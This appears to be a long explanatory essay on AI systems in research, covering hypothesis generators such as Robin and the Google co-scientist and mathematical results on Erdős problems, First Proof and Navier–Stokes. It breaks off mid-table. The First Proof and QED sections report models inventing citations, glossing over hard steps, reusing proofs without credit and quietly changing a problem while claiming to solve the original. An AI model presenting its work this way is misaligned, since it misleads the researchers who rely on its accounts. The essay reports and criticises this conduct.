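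They had not yet published this result when they put the question to the co-scientist. Gottweis, Penadés and colleagues (2025) explain in *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer* that they chose this design because a new hypothesis can take decades to validate, whereas a known but unpublished answer can be checked immediately. After two days, the system's top suggestion was that the shells take tails from different phages. Penadés was so surprised that he wrote to Google to ask whether it had access to his computer, and Google said it did not.

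### The dispute over earlier hints

Live Science's *Google's AI 'co-scientist' cracked 10-year superbug problem in just 2 days* was typical of the coverage, although only the ten years included the experiments that proved the hypothesis. The Imperial team said that it would still have needed those experiments, but that starting with the right idea might have saved it years.

The system's input also included a strong hint, the same team's 2023 paper on how this family of DNA elements "steals bacteriophage tails to spread in nature". At the time, the researchers thought that an element could take tails only from phages infecting the same cell. They later found that it could also pick up tails floating outside the cell. The remaining step was to drop that one restriction, which the system may have done simply by overlooking it. Penadés accepts that everything was already published "but in different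 bits". *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, the version of Google's paper published in Nature, says that the system had "only minimal background information", which is misleading if that information included the 2023 paper.

The hint did not make the question trivial, since none of the other AI systems that Penadés's team tried found the answer. Some failed even when the team gave them the paper describing the answer. The co-scientist also put the right answer at the top of its list, which is more impressive than including it among dozens of guesses. The test is good evidence that the system could connect published findings better than other AI tools of early 2025, but weak evidence that it could find something the literature did not already suggest.

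Google has since offered the system to individual researchers and says that people at more than 100 institutions helped develop it. The company calls it a partner and not a replacement for scientific expertise. *Two AI-based science assistants succeed with drug-retargeting tasks*, an article about the Nature paper and a similar paper on a system called Robin, describes the two systems' hypotheses as largely straightforward, of the form "this drug will work for that".

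### Robin

FutureHouse, which audited Humanity's Last Exam, also built Robin, which went further by analysing experimental results. In *Robin*, Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025) used it to look for a treatment for dry age-related macular degeneration, the main cause of irreversible sight loss in rich countries.

Starting from the name of the disease, Robin reviewed 151 papers and proposed ten possible mechanisms, each with a laboratory test. A language model ranked the proposals by comparing them in pairs. The top-ranked proposal was to find drugs that help certain cells at the back of the eye engulf and clear debris. Robin then reviewed about 400 papers on that subject and listed 30 existing drugs, ranked in the same way.

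Researchers tested the top five candidates on a standard line of human eye cells. Robin had suggested giving the cells pieces of light-sensitive cells to engulf, but the researchers used fluorescent beads because they had them. Robin's data-analysis agent processed the measurements, and a drug called Y-27632 looked promising. Robin then proposed a follow-up experiment, which showed a threefold rise in the activity of a gene that helps cells pump out fats. It also proposed more drugs. The researchers tested ten, and ripasudil, which Japan has approved for glaucoma, performed best.

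Robin's analysis put the effect of ripasudil at 7.5 times the level in untreated cells, while a human analysis of the same experiment put it at 1.75 times. The paper gives the second figure in brackets and does not discuss the gap. It describes the two methods as similar, except that the human analyst also subtracted a minimal background signal. Both analyses found that the drug helped, but anyone deciding whether to fund a clinical trial would want to know which figure is right.

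Robin's idea also had a clear source, a paper it had read showing that Y-27632, a drug in the same class as ripasudil, helps such eye cells engulf more material. Researchers had already suggested that class for the wet form of the disease. Ghareeb and colleagues say Robin was the first to propose it for the dry form because of its effect on engulfing debris, and describe this as combining insights already in the literature. They argue that such combinations are valuable because people often take years to notice them. Scientists understood how dabrafenib, a cancer drug, acts on cells about ten years before they found that it protects hearing, which they could have predicted from that knowledge.

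People still did a good deal of the thinking in Robin's research, although according to the paper Robin automated "the key intellectual steps of the scientific process". Experts had to write careful instructions before the data-analysis agent gave reliable results, and someone had to turn Robin's outlines into procedures that a laboratory could follow. Robin also called its tools in almost the same order every time, so the team replaced the agent that chose the order with a fixed script. In effect, the model filled in the steps of a research process that people had designed.

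Nature published the work in May 2026, on the same day as Google's paper. Its claims were more modest than the preprint's, with "a novel treatment" changed to "promising therapeutic candidates" in the abstract. Even so, an economics blog quoted the new abstract under the heading *Robin (it's happening)* (2026). *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* (Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues, 2026) adds some new evidence from tests on cells taken more directly from human eyes, and a second candidate, KL001, which acts on the cells' daily rhythm. Robin's makers told The Scientist, in *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness*, that the discovery was not yet a "move-37" moment, a reference to a famous and unexpected move by the Go program AlphaGo. They also said that ripasudil needed further validation before it could count as a viable treatment.

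### Kosmos

Robin's successor, Kosmos, came out in November 2025. It takes a research goal and a dataset and works by itself for up to 12 hours. Earlier agents tended to lose track of what they were doing on long tasks. *Kosmos* (2025) describes a shared record of findings that keeps the system's agents on the same goal through about 200 separate pieces of work. In an average run, the agents execute 42,000 lines of code and read 1,500 papers, then write reports in which every statement cites either code or a paper.

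Independent scientists checked statements from these reports and judged 79.4% of them accurate. This error rate is a serious problem when conclusions build on one another. If a conclusion depends on five statements and errors are independent, all five will be right only about 32% of the time. The citations help readers find the errors, but readers still have to check the statements.

Scientists who collaborated on the project estimated that one full run of Kosmos did the equivalent of six months of their own research. That figure is hard to interpret because it is the users' own impression, and people are poor at estimating how long they would have taken to do work they did not do. The paper also presents seven discoveries, in fields from neuroscience to materials science. Three reproduce existing findings that Kosmos had not read, and the other four are new. Like the gene-transfer test,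 the three reproductions let scientists compare the system's conclusions with known answers.

### GPT-5 in science

In the same month OpenAI published *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester and colleagues, 2025), a collection of cases in mathematics, physics, astronomy, computer science, biology and materials science in which GPT-5 contributed a new step to scientists' ongoing research. The cases include four new mathematical results, which the human authors checked carefully. Half of the 14 authors worked at OpenAI, and the others included Gowers.

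The scientists in this paper chose the problems, directed the conversation and decided which suggestions to keep. Most researchers would use such a model this way, so the paper is a good guide to what a skilled user can get from it. But a collection of successes does not show how often the model succeeds. A model that gives a mathematician one good idea in twenty questions is worth using, but it would be unwise to let it work unsupervised.

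The checking mattered because, in October, an OpenAI executive had presented solutions to Erdős problems as new when GPT-5 had found them in existing papers. Given the proofs of 2026, the collection's mathematical results now look like an early sign of much larger advances in mathematics. There has been no comparable jump in biology or materials science, where researchers still have to wait for experiments to test new ideas.

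### The study that MIT disowned

A few good examples cannot show whether AI speeds up research as a whole, but one study seemed to have measured this. In November 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), posted a paper about a materials research laboratory that had introduced an AI tool. According to Futurism, the paper purported to show that the tool greatly increased productivity and scientific discovery but made the scientists less happy. Daron Acemoglu, who had just won the Nobel Prize in economics, called the paper "fantastic". His colleague David Autor said he was "floored", according to The BS Detector's *AI, Materials, and Fraud, Oh My!* The Wall Street Journal, The Atlantic and Nature covered the paper.

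In January 2025 a computer scientist who knew materials science raised doubts about the paper with Acemoglu and Autor, according to TechCrunch's *MIT disavows doctoral student paper on AI’s productivity benefits*. They alerted MIT, which held a confidential review. MIT's *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025), published that May, states that the university has "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". MIT asked the preprint server and the journal considering the paper to withdraw it, and said its author was no longer at the university. Privacy law prevented MIT from giving details. Acemoglu and Autor said they spoke out because the paper was already influencing projections about AI and science.

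The withdrawal removes what had looked like the best measurement of how much AI helps scientists, so estimates that relied on the paper need other support. It is not evidence that AI fails to help scientists. It also shows how widely a claim can spread when readers cannot check it. Nobody outside could inspect the laboratory's records, whereas anyone can check AlphaEvolve's result by multiplying out its 48 products.

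In 2023 Google announced that researchers had made around 40 new materials with the help of its AI system GNoME. In 2024 Robert Palgrave of University College London analysed the materials and concluded that none was new.

### Testing research directly

By 2026 the discussion had moved on to whether AI could automate AI research, which needs no wet laboratory and would, if automated, speed up all further progress. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in his newsletter Import AI (2026) that Claude Mythos Preview had scored 93.9% on SWE-Bench, a benchmark of real software problems, and that most people he met at leading AI companies now wrote all their code through AI. He concluded that AI could already automate a major component of AI research.

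Writing code is only part of research, though, and benchmarks mostly test what a computer can grade. AI as Normal Technology complains in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* that success on such narrow tasks has led people to speculate that full automation is imminent. Another way to test the whole process is to have AI write papers and submit them for peer review. But reviewers are overworked, and their verdicts vary a lot by chance.

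In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues used a design much like that of the gene-transfer test. They took two good unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a major AI conference, and gave leading AI agents each paper's central question, six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on either question, and the papers' authors, who graded the results, rejected both.

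Two papers are a very small sample. The graders had also spent a long time on their own approach and might have undervalued a different one. Even so, they know the question well and could recognise good work that no program could score. The agents failed at the part that benchmarks measure least. A failure at the engineering would have been easy to dismiss, since developers would probably soon fix it.

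Some questions in AI research have a numerical score, as AlphaEvolve's problems do, but each attempt takes much longer to test. AlphaEvolve can try a huge number of small programs because its evaluator scores each one quickly. Testing a training method means training a model, so a researcher has to guess in advance which few ideas are worth trying.

### Sorting the claims

| Kind of work | Cases | What decides whether the answer is right | What people supplied |
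|---|---|---|---|
| Search with an automatic score | AlphaEvolve | A program | The problem, a starting program and the scoring rule |
| Hypothesis from the literature | Co-scientist, Robin | Laboratory experiments | The goal, the experiments and the choice of what to pursue |
| Independent research from question to result | The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested | Researchers who know the subject | The question and a budget |

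Kosmos falls between the last two rows of the table, because it analyses data on its own but people choose the goal and supply the data. The GPT-5 examples do not fit the table well, since the scientists stayed in charge throughout.

AlphaEvolve's success supports Yudkowsky's narrow prediction that AI will become very good at anything with a definite test. It supports a wider conclusion only to the extent that people can turn other work into a search with a trustworthy score that is quick to compute. Setting up such a search took experts months in the AlphaEvolve projects.

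The biological results show that models can use their wide reading to make connections that specialists miss. This is an advantage over people, who can't read 1,500 papers in a day. But the best ideas from the co-scientist and Robin were each one step away from a published paper, and people had to test whether they were true. Producing such ideas faster will help most where good hypotheses are scarce and experiments are cheap.

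Some systems cover every stage of research. *The more you automate, the less you see* lists one, The AI Scientist, which generates hypotheses, runs experiments, writes papers and reviews them. It works in computer science, where experiments are code. But a system can cover every stage without answering a hard question well, and the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested did not answer one well. In a reply to a reader of Import AI, Clark concedes that there is little evidence of AI producing big insights that change a field. Clark adds that automating engineering alone would still have major effects, such as faster companies that need fewer people.

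Epoch AI has proposed a more gradual measure of progress, which divides AI research into more than sixty tasks and rates from 0 to 5 how far current systems automate each one. Kirgis and colleagues' results suggest that the ratings will rise first for engineering tasks and later for those that require judgement about open-ended questions.

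## Erdős problems and the unit distance conjecture

New research is much easier to check in mathematics than in biology, because a specialist can check a proof by reading it. By late 2025 AI companies were looking for open problems to try in bulk. The most convenient source was the work of Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who wrote more than 1,500 papers and included conjectures throughout them. In 2023 the mathematician Thomas Bloom began collecting these conjectures on a website, ErdosProblems.com. According to Bubeck and colleagues, the site listed 1,105 problems on 31 October 2025, 685 of them "open".

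On this site, "open" means roughly that at least one professional mathematician has searched the internet for a published solution and found none. Generations of specialists have tried and failed to solve some of these problems. Others appeared once in an old paper, and perhaps nobody has worked on them seriously since.

### The October 2025 retraction

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president of science, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems. In fact the model had found existing solutions in papers that Bloom did not know about. Bloom called the announcement "a dramatic misrepresentation" and Weil deleted it. Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, called the episode embarrassing, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

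Finding the papers was still useful, because a paper that settles an Erdős problem may not mention Erdős. One 1981 paper seems to contain an unwitting answer to Problem 1089 in a passing remark. GPT-5 also found partial progress on ten other problems and helped to correct a misprint in the statement of another. Weil mistakenly treated the website's label as proof that nobody had solved the problems.

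### Aletheia's 700 attempts

In December 2025, Google DeepMind tried all 700 or so problems that the site still marked as open. It used Aletheia, a research agent that is built on Gemini Deep Think and writes, checks and revises proofs in English. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh et al., 2026) gives the numbers for every stage, which companies rarely publish.

| Stage | Number |
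|---|---|
| Problems tried | 700 |
| Answers that Aletheia's own checker thought might be correct | 212 |
| Answers that people could clearly mark right or wrong | 200 |
| Technically correct | 63 |
| Correct and addressing the intended question | 13 |
| New, as far as the team could tell | 4 |

Of the 63 technically correct answers, 50 solved a problem that Erdős had not meant to pose. Sometimes the website or Erdős's own paper had left out a condition, which made the problem too easy. More often Aletheia misread a technical term with two accepted meanings, because nobody had given it the site's conventions.

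Searching for earlier solutions took longer than checking the proofs. At one point the team believed it had nine new results, but the number fell to four as its members and outside experts found more papers with earlier solutions. Problem 397 turned out to be a variant of a question from China's 2012 selection test for the IMO. Aletheia's working showed no sign of copying in such cases, but the model might have learned a solution in training and reproduced it without credit. Feng and colleagues call this form of contamination "subconscious plagiarism".

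The team judged that none of the four new solutions would make a research paper on its own, and that some were at the level of student exercises. The best was for Problem 1051, but one of the five mathematicians who graded the original proof rejected it because it relied on unspecified "standard comparison theorems". The team concluded that the problems Aletheia solved had stayed open because they were obscure rather than difficult.

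Four in 700 is about 0.6%, but this isn't quite a success rate. The team did not have time to grade the answers the checker rejected, and some of the 700 problems were not really open.

The retraction had drawn a lot of attention to Bloom's site. Terence Tao, a Fields Medalist at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), set up a public wiki to track AI contributions. By early February 2026, Feng and colleagues counted ten problems on which AI had produced something new by itself, including Aletheia's four. Kevin Barreto, a co-author who had worked on four of the others, stressed that their proofs closely followed earlier human arguments.

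Like OpenAI's collection of GPT-5 cases, the wiki can't show how often AI succeeds. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey that Tao co-wrote, cautions that its selected cases do not provide "a field-wide estimate of research success". *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026) likewise does not treat its table of open-problem claims as a definitive count of problems solved.

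### 3,800 questions from recent papers

Mathematicians often end a paper with questions they could not answer. In *Bolzano*, Zámečník, Kripner and colleagues (2026) used language models to extract about 3,800 such questions from papers in combinatorics and theoretical computer science. They then ran their open-source system, Bolzano, on each one without human guidance. In every round, one model tries to prove something, and a second criticises the attempt and selects what to keep in shared notes for the next round. The models had no web access and could not run code.

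Bolzano flagged 485 answers as promising, and the team estimates that 214 questions, or 5.6%, were solved. That estimate relies partly on language models' assessments of the proofs. The firmest results are four from papers accepted at STOC 2026, a leading conference in theoretical computer science. The team checked these four carefully and the papers' authors confirmed them, though for two the authors reviewed only the main idea.

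One of the four concerns a bowl-shaped function of two variables, a polynomial of degree four with fractions as coefficients. The task is to find a point where the function is zero or less. Bolzano constructed an example in which the only such point has irrational coordinates, so a computer that stores numbers as exact fractions could not represent the solution.

Bolzano's rate is about ten times Aletheia's, but the rates are hard to compare. Bolzano used newer models and a looser count, and a question from a recent paper may never have been seriously attempted by anyone except the paper's authors. Both teams found that checking the answers had become the bottleneck.

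### First Proof

Tests that use questions with known but unpublished answers, such as the gene-transfer test of Google's co-scientist, avoid much of this trouble. Mathematicians run First Proof, which takes this approach with ten research questions at a time.

| Batch (2026) | Longest human proof | Who ran the systems | Best results out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 5 pages | The entrants | Aletheia 6, an internal OpenAI model about 5 |
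| June | 8 pages | First Proof | ProofCouncil 6, GPT-5.5 Pro and UCLA's scaffold 5 each |
| October | 12 pages | First Proof | ProofCouncil 9, GPT-6 Astra 7 |

The February batch was an informal trial. Eleven mathematicians released ten lemmas from their current research and gave the public a week to try them. *First Proof* (2026) describes the trial as a test of "the final and most well-specified stage of math research", in which people have already settled the question and the framework. The organisers did not grade the answers or check how much people had helped. The scores in the table come from later expert reviews summarised in Liu's *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026). OpenAI acknowledged in *First Proof submissions* that, for some problems, people had chosen the best of a few attempts to present.

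The organisers ran every system themselves for the June batch. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports that each system had one attempt at the ten problems, with a 24-hour limit. Contributors had already tried the problems on several leading models with a 30-minute limit, and none had solved any of the final ten. Thirty specialists then refereed the solutions as they would for a journal, without knowing which system had written each one. A solution passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. According to Nature, this was the first test to combine research-level questions, problems absent from the training data and formal grading by mathematicians.

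At least one system passed on seven of the ten problems. ProofCouncil, a scaffold built mainly on GPT-5.5 Pro, scored six. It would probably have scored seven, but errors in OpenAI's service stopped it from answering Problem 6, which GPT-5.5 Pro solved alone. ProofCouncil's proof for a problem about random processes took a different route from the human proof and established a slightly stronger intermediate result. The referees rated ProofCouncil's proof essentially flawless.

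Other solutions were poor in ways that would be hard for a non-specialist to spot. In its solution to a geometry problem from Larry Guth of MIT, GPT-5.5 Pro cited one of Guth's own papers for a theorem that the paper does not contain. The invented theorem was essentially the statement the model had to prove, so the rest of the proof was easy. Another problem was similar to one Richard Schwartz had already solved, about how short a strip of paper can be and still form a Möbius band. Three systems solved the new problem by adapting his proof. Two never cited Schwartz's paper, though they reused its labels for points, and the third cited it only for a different part of the argument. The referees thought this would count as plagiarism if a person did it.

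ProofCouncil's jump from six to nine in October is probably not luck, because a system with a 60% chance on each problem would get nine or more right only about one time in twenty. But the problems were new, so some of the gain could be because they were easier. The models had also changed. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) lists GPT-6 Astra, two Claude models and a Gemini model among those ProofCouncil called. GPT-6 Astra on its own cost less than a third as much as GPT-5.5 Pro had in June.

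The most surprising score in October was a zero for a system built on Kimi K3, an open-weight model, which anyone can download. According to First Proof, all its answers contained major errors, and producing them cost about $2,000 in total. Kimi K3 had earned a gold-medal score on that summer's IMO problems, so a gold medal is evidently a poor predictor of performance on research problems. The October batch also introduced negative marks for wrong answers, which gave systems a reason to leave a problem blank.

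A new system's good score on the June problems means less now that the solutions are public. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports ten passes out of ten for a system called Ansatz. Ansatz ran without web access, and its conclusions were graded against the published answers and the referees' summaries.

As with FrontierMath, the systems don't have to ask a good question or invent a useful definition. Abouzaid and colleagues consider these skills at least as important as proving things, and admit they have no concrete proposal for measuring them.

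### How the proofs go wrong

First Proof's referees complained that the systems handled routine steps in meticulous detail and glossed over the hard ones. *QED* (An, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem in tests that gave research problems to Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, the coding agents of three leading companies. At the crucial step, a model would write "clearly" or "it is straightforward to verify" about a claim that was neither clear nor easy to verify. Models also invented citations and dropped a plan at the first serious difficulty, so they cycled through strategies without finishing any.

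The most misleading error a model can make on an open problem is to change the question. It may add an assumption, weaken the conclusion or prove only a special case, then present the result as a proof of the original theorem. Every step can be valid, so a reader who checks only the steps will miss the change. Aletheia's 50 misdirected answers had a similar effect, although most came from ambiguous wording. A Lean check won't catch the change if the formal statement contains it too.

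The other three failures on An and colleagues' list come from how people set up the models. A model that checks its own work in the same session tends to accept it. A checker with too many things to look for misses some of them. A system that relies on one model has all of that model's blind spots.

An and colleagues built a system, QED, to counter each failure. For example, it uses separate models to write and check proofs, and it compares the problem statement word by word with the original. Seven experts proposed 18 research projects that had no known solution, and QED completed five of them without guidance. The experts thought three of the five were comparable to work in established specialist journals. In one configuration, QED's checker accepted 17 of 214 candidate proofs, and the experts agreed that all 17 were correct. That is encouraging, but even if one in ten of the proofs it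 accepts were wrong, it would still accept 17 correct proofs in a row about one time in six.

### Points one unit apart

On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved the unit distance conjecture, Problem 90 on Bloom's list. OpenAI (2026) quotes a 2005 textbook that calls the underlying question "possibly the best known (and simplest to explain) problem in combinatorial geometry". Gowers (2026), in *AI solves the Erdős unit distance problem*, wrote that many mathematicians had tried it. Aletheia's successes could be explained by nobody having tried very hard, but that explanation does not fit this result.

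In 1946, Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Three points can form an equilateral triangle with unit sides, which gives three pairs. A fourth point can form a second triangle on one of those sides, which brings the total to five. Five is the maximum for four points, because four points in a plane cannot all be the same distance from one another.

For large n, a square grid is a natural choice. If neighbouring points are one unit apart, each point away from the edge has four others at distance 1, which makes about 2n pairs, since each pair involves two points. A finer grid gives more pairs. With a spacing of 1/5, points five spaces apart along a row are at distance 1, and so are points separated by three spaces across and four up, because 3² + 4² = 5². Each point away from the edge now has 12 others at distance 1, which makes about 6n pairs.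 With a spacing of 1/√65 it has 16, because 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7².

As n grows, finer grids allow more unit steps from each point, but this number rises very slowly. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better. Under his conjecture, the maximum number of unit distances among n points is n^(1+o(1)), where o(1) shrinks towards zero as n grows. For any fixed δ above zero, the maximum would therefore eventually fall below n^(1+δ).

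OpenAI's model found an infinite family of arrangements of n points with n^(1+δ) pairs one unit apart, for a fixed positive δ, which contradicts the unit distance conjecture. Will Sawin, a mathematician at Princeton, then showed that δ can be 0.014, according to Summarised Essays' *An OpenAI Model Has Disproved a Central Conjecture in Discrete Geometry* (2026).

For a million points, n^1.014 is only about 1.2 million, while the grid with a spacing of 1/5 has nearly 6 million pairs one unit apart. The new bound overtakes the grids only when n is extremely large, but that still refutes the conjecture, which is about what happens as n grows without limit. The original question remains open because the true maximum could be much higher than the new bound. A 1984 theorem shows that it is at most a constant times n^(4/3).

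The number of unit steps in a grid depends on how many ways a whole number can be written as a sum of two squares. That depends on how the number factorises among numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i² = −1. The model's construction uses number fields, a broad family of number systems that includes this one. It also uses a Golod–Shafarevich argument, a standard way to show that certain towers of ever larger number fields never end. Few people would look there for a way to arrange points in a plane. Liu reports that, because of this novelty, many mathematicians consider the result worthy of a top journal such as the *Annals*.

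### What the model did alone

The construction and its proof came from a system that OpenAI described as a general-purpose reasoning model. Nine mathematicians, including Gowers, Litt, Bloom and Sawin, then checked the argument and wrote a companion paper to explain it.

Gowers called the solution a milestone in AI mathematics. Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem that stumped humans* (2026) reports that Litt, who had expected AI to settle mostly minor conjectures in 2026, wrote that it was the first autonomous AI result "that I find exciting in itself". OpenAI chose whom to show the result to and published their responses, so these reactions are not a random sample of opinion. But Bloom, who had publicly embarrassed the company seven months earlier, was one of the nine who checked the proof.

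A milder version of the obscurity argument remains. Most mathematicians believed the conjecture, so they probably spent more effort trying to prove it than looking for a counterexample. Experts on arranging points also tend not to specialize in number fields. A model trained on a broad range of work in both subjects has an advantage on a problem like this, but the advantage may be smaller on problems that need a new theory. The announcement also doesn't reveal how many other famous problems the model failed to solve.

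Days later, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos had independently found a slightly weaker disproof of the conjecture. In August, OpenAI published solutions to ten more open problems, found by a model called Astra, and Bloom rated them above the unit distance result, according to SiliconANGLE.

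## Navier–Stokes and OpenAI's release of 722 papers

The Navier–Stokes problem is famous well beyond mathematics, unlike the unit distance conjecture, which is known mainly to mathematicians. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. Only one of the seven had been solved before September 2026.

### Can a smooth flow break down?

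The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law, force equals mass times acceleration, to fluids. Engineers and forecasters use them for aircraft, weather and blood flow. For a fluid of constant density they are

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f, with ∇·u = 0.

Here u is the fluid's velocity at each point and time. The left side is the acceleration of a small piece of fluid as it moves. The terms on the right are the push from differences in pressure p, the friction due to the viscosity ν, and any outside force f, such as gravity or the push of a propeller. The second equation means the fluid cannot be compressed.

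The problem is whether a flow that starts smoothly must stay smooth, or whether its speed can become infinite somewhere within a finite time, which mathematicians call a singularity or blowup. Viscosity counteracts blowup by evening out differences in speed. In 1934 Jean Leray proved that solutions always exist in a generalised sense, but nobody knew whether they stay smooth. Real fluids consist of molecules and never reach infinite speed, so a blowup is a failure of the equations and has no immediate practical consequences.

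Limited energy does not by itself prevent a blowup. Suppose a swirl shrinks to half its size in every direction while its speed doubles. Its volume falls to an eighth and its energy per unit of volume rises fourfold, so its total energy halves. The swirl could repeat this forever without running out of energy. Each round would take a quarter as long as the one before, because the fluid has half as far to go at twice the speed. If the first round lasts one second, all the rounds together would last 1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + … = 4/3 seconds, by which time the speed would be infinite. The hard part is showing whether the equations allow anything like this.

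Charles Fefferman of Princeton wrote the official description of the problem, which accepts a proof of any one of four statements. Statements A and B are the claims that a flow with no outside force always stays smooth, in infinite space (A) and in a space that repeats periodically (B). Statements C and D are the claims that a flow can break down in those same settings, and they allow a smooth outside force. Someone could therefore solve the official problem by proving C without showing whether a fluid can break down with no force acting on it.

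### What OpenAI proved

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof of C and D. In OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), a smooth force sets a fluid moving from rest. The fluid forms a vortex that spirals inwards and stretches into a long, thin shape, and the core speeds up as it shrinks. The energy stays finite throughout. An infinite force would make a blowup trivial, so the other terms in the equation have to grow without limit and still cancel almost exactly, leaving only a smooth force.

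According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, the proof draws heavily on work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Spain. *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term* (Tao, 2026) describes their strategy. They start with a smooth flow and add a fine ripple shortly before the planned blowup. The existing flow amplifies the ripple exponentially until the ripple dominates the flow and amplifies a finer ripple in turn. Each ripple requires a small correction to the force. After infinitely many rounds, the flow has a singularity.

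The corrections must also add up to a smooth force, which Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had not achieved. If a correction has size a and oscillates about k times per unit of length, its first derivative has size roughly ak, its second ak², and so on. A smooth function has derivatives of every order, so the corrections must shrink faster than any power of 1/k as k grows. Corrections of size 1/k², for example, would be too large, because their second derivatives would all be about the same size and their sum would not be finite.

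OpenAI used an unreleased model that it describes as significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra. On 1 September, OpenAI set groups of agents to work on all the open Millennium problems and a few others. One of the easier problems concerned the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. Nearly 100 agents took about 50 hours to prove that solutions to these equations can blow up with no outside force. OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler proof. It also used its coding agent, Codex, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on.

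The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents running at once. They had a proof on 5 September, about 88 hours after the start, and GPT-6 Astra needed another 17 hours to write it in Lean and check it. The models generated about 130 billion tokens (short pieces of text) in the work on Navier–Stokes. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta that the computation cost several million dollars. People chose where to send the agents and when to share ideas between groups, but by OpenAI's account the ideas themselves came from the agents.

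Fefferman told Quanta he was thrilled that the problem was solved. Liu is less impressed and writes that mathematicians expected the version with a force to be much easier and find it less interesting. Liu also mentions a dispute about whether the Lean statement matches the informal one. The day before the announcement, Tao had written that a blowup with a smooth force looked feasible in the near future. Tao sees solving such problems mainly as a means to understanding, and thinks that without that understanding even Navier–Stokes matters much less than the popular media suggest. OpenAI said it did not intend to claim the prize.

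### The dispute over credit

About twelve hours before OpenAI's announcement, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University released related results with Alpöge. They proved blowup with a smooth force for the Euler equations and two simpler fluid models, but not for Navier–Stokes.

Buckmaster says this was a private collaboration, unconnected with Alpöge's job at Anthropic. The collaborators had spent most of a year extending Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's work with the help of several AI models, and had put all their drafts into OpenAI's Codex. They had the Euler result on 15 August and had checked it in Lean a week later. They planned to spend weeks making it readable, but released it early because word of their progress had reached OpenAI. Buckmaster apologised for the Euler paper, calling it "AI slop".

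On 6 September Buckmaster spoke to OpenAI staff, who said that their model had proved blowup for Navier–Stokes with a force. This worried him because he knew of almost nobody else trying that route. According to Buckmaster, OpenAI at first played down how much its staff had guided the model. He also says the staff suggested he write up the Navier–Stokes result without Alpöge, which he refused to do. He asked whether the model had learned from his Codex sessions and got no answer. He stressed that he did not know whether OpenAI had used the data and that he was not accusing anyone.

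OpenAI says it started work after hearing a rumour that someone had solved two Millennium problems. Once its proof was complete, it contacted the pair, believing that they had also solved Navier–Stokes, and offered a joint announcement that would recognise their priority. It says neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before publication. It cannot rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped to improve its models, but considers this unlikely. OpenAI also credits the pair with proving the forced Euler result first.

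Both sides agree that a rumour set off OpenAI's effort. The rumour alone was valuable, because a company is more willing to spend millions of dollars on a problem if it thinks someone has just solved it. The choice of a forced flow is weak evidence of a leak, since OpenAI says it assigned agents to all four official statements. OpenAI's Euler proof is better evidence that the model could do this kind of work independently, because it involves no outside force and Buckmaster and Alpöge had not proved that version. But if Buckmaster and Alpöge's drafts were in the training data, the Navier–Stokes result would be partly due to contamination, and outsiders cannot check whether they were.

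In remarks quoted by Willison, Tao warned that even a rumour can now set off a huge AI effort that flattens a project before it reaches its potential, so mathematicians may stop sharing promising ideas. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) also raises the question of whether researchers can safely use AI companies' tools for unpublished work. Fefferman called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story. Martínez-Zoroa said it would have been nice to finish the job themselves, but was happy for Buckmaster.

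### Blowup without a force

On 20 November, the day Alpöge released the Riemann proof, he and Buckmaster posted a proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up with no outside force. This result is stronger than OpenAI's. It disproves statement A and also implies C, because a force of zero counts as smooth.

The approach is also different, and in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Tao describes it as one of the routes that experts had expected to work. A computer first finds an approximate solution that repeats itself at smaller and smaller scales, like the shrinking swirl above. A theorem about small errors then shows that an exact solution lies close to it. Tao finds the general strategy clear but says that the paper still needs work to become a professionally written proof.

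The Lean code is about 600,000 lines long. Liu notes that the numerical part of the proof was not yet public, so other people could not check the whole argument. The same day, Alpöge, Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu released a more readable proof of blowup for the Euler equations without a force, also with Lean code.

### Hundreds of papers at once

In August, OpenAI published solutions to ten problems in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. Each problem had seen no progress on its main result for at least ten years (Willison, 2026). OpenAI estimated that the tokens needed to find the solutions cost roughly $2,000 in total, according to *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. But it did not say how many other problems the model had tried.

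On 6 October OpenAI released far more results and did give that number. The release contained 722 papers on 372 problems. The figures below come from Leech and colleagues, with percentages converted into approximate numbers of problems.

| October release | Number of problems |
|---|---|
| Attempted | About 4,000 |
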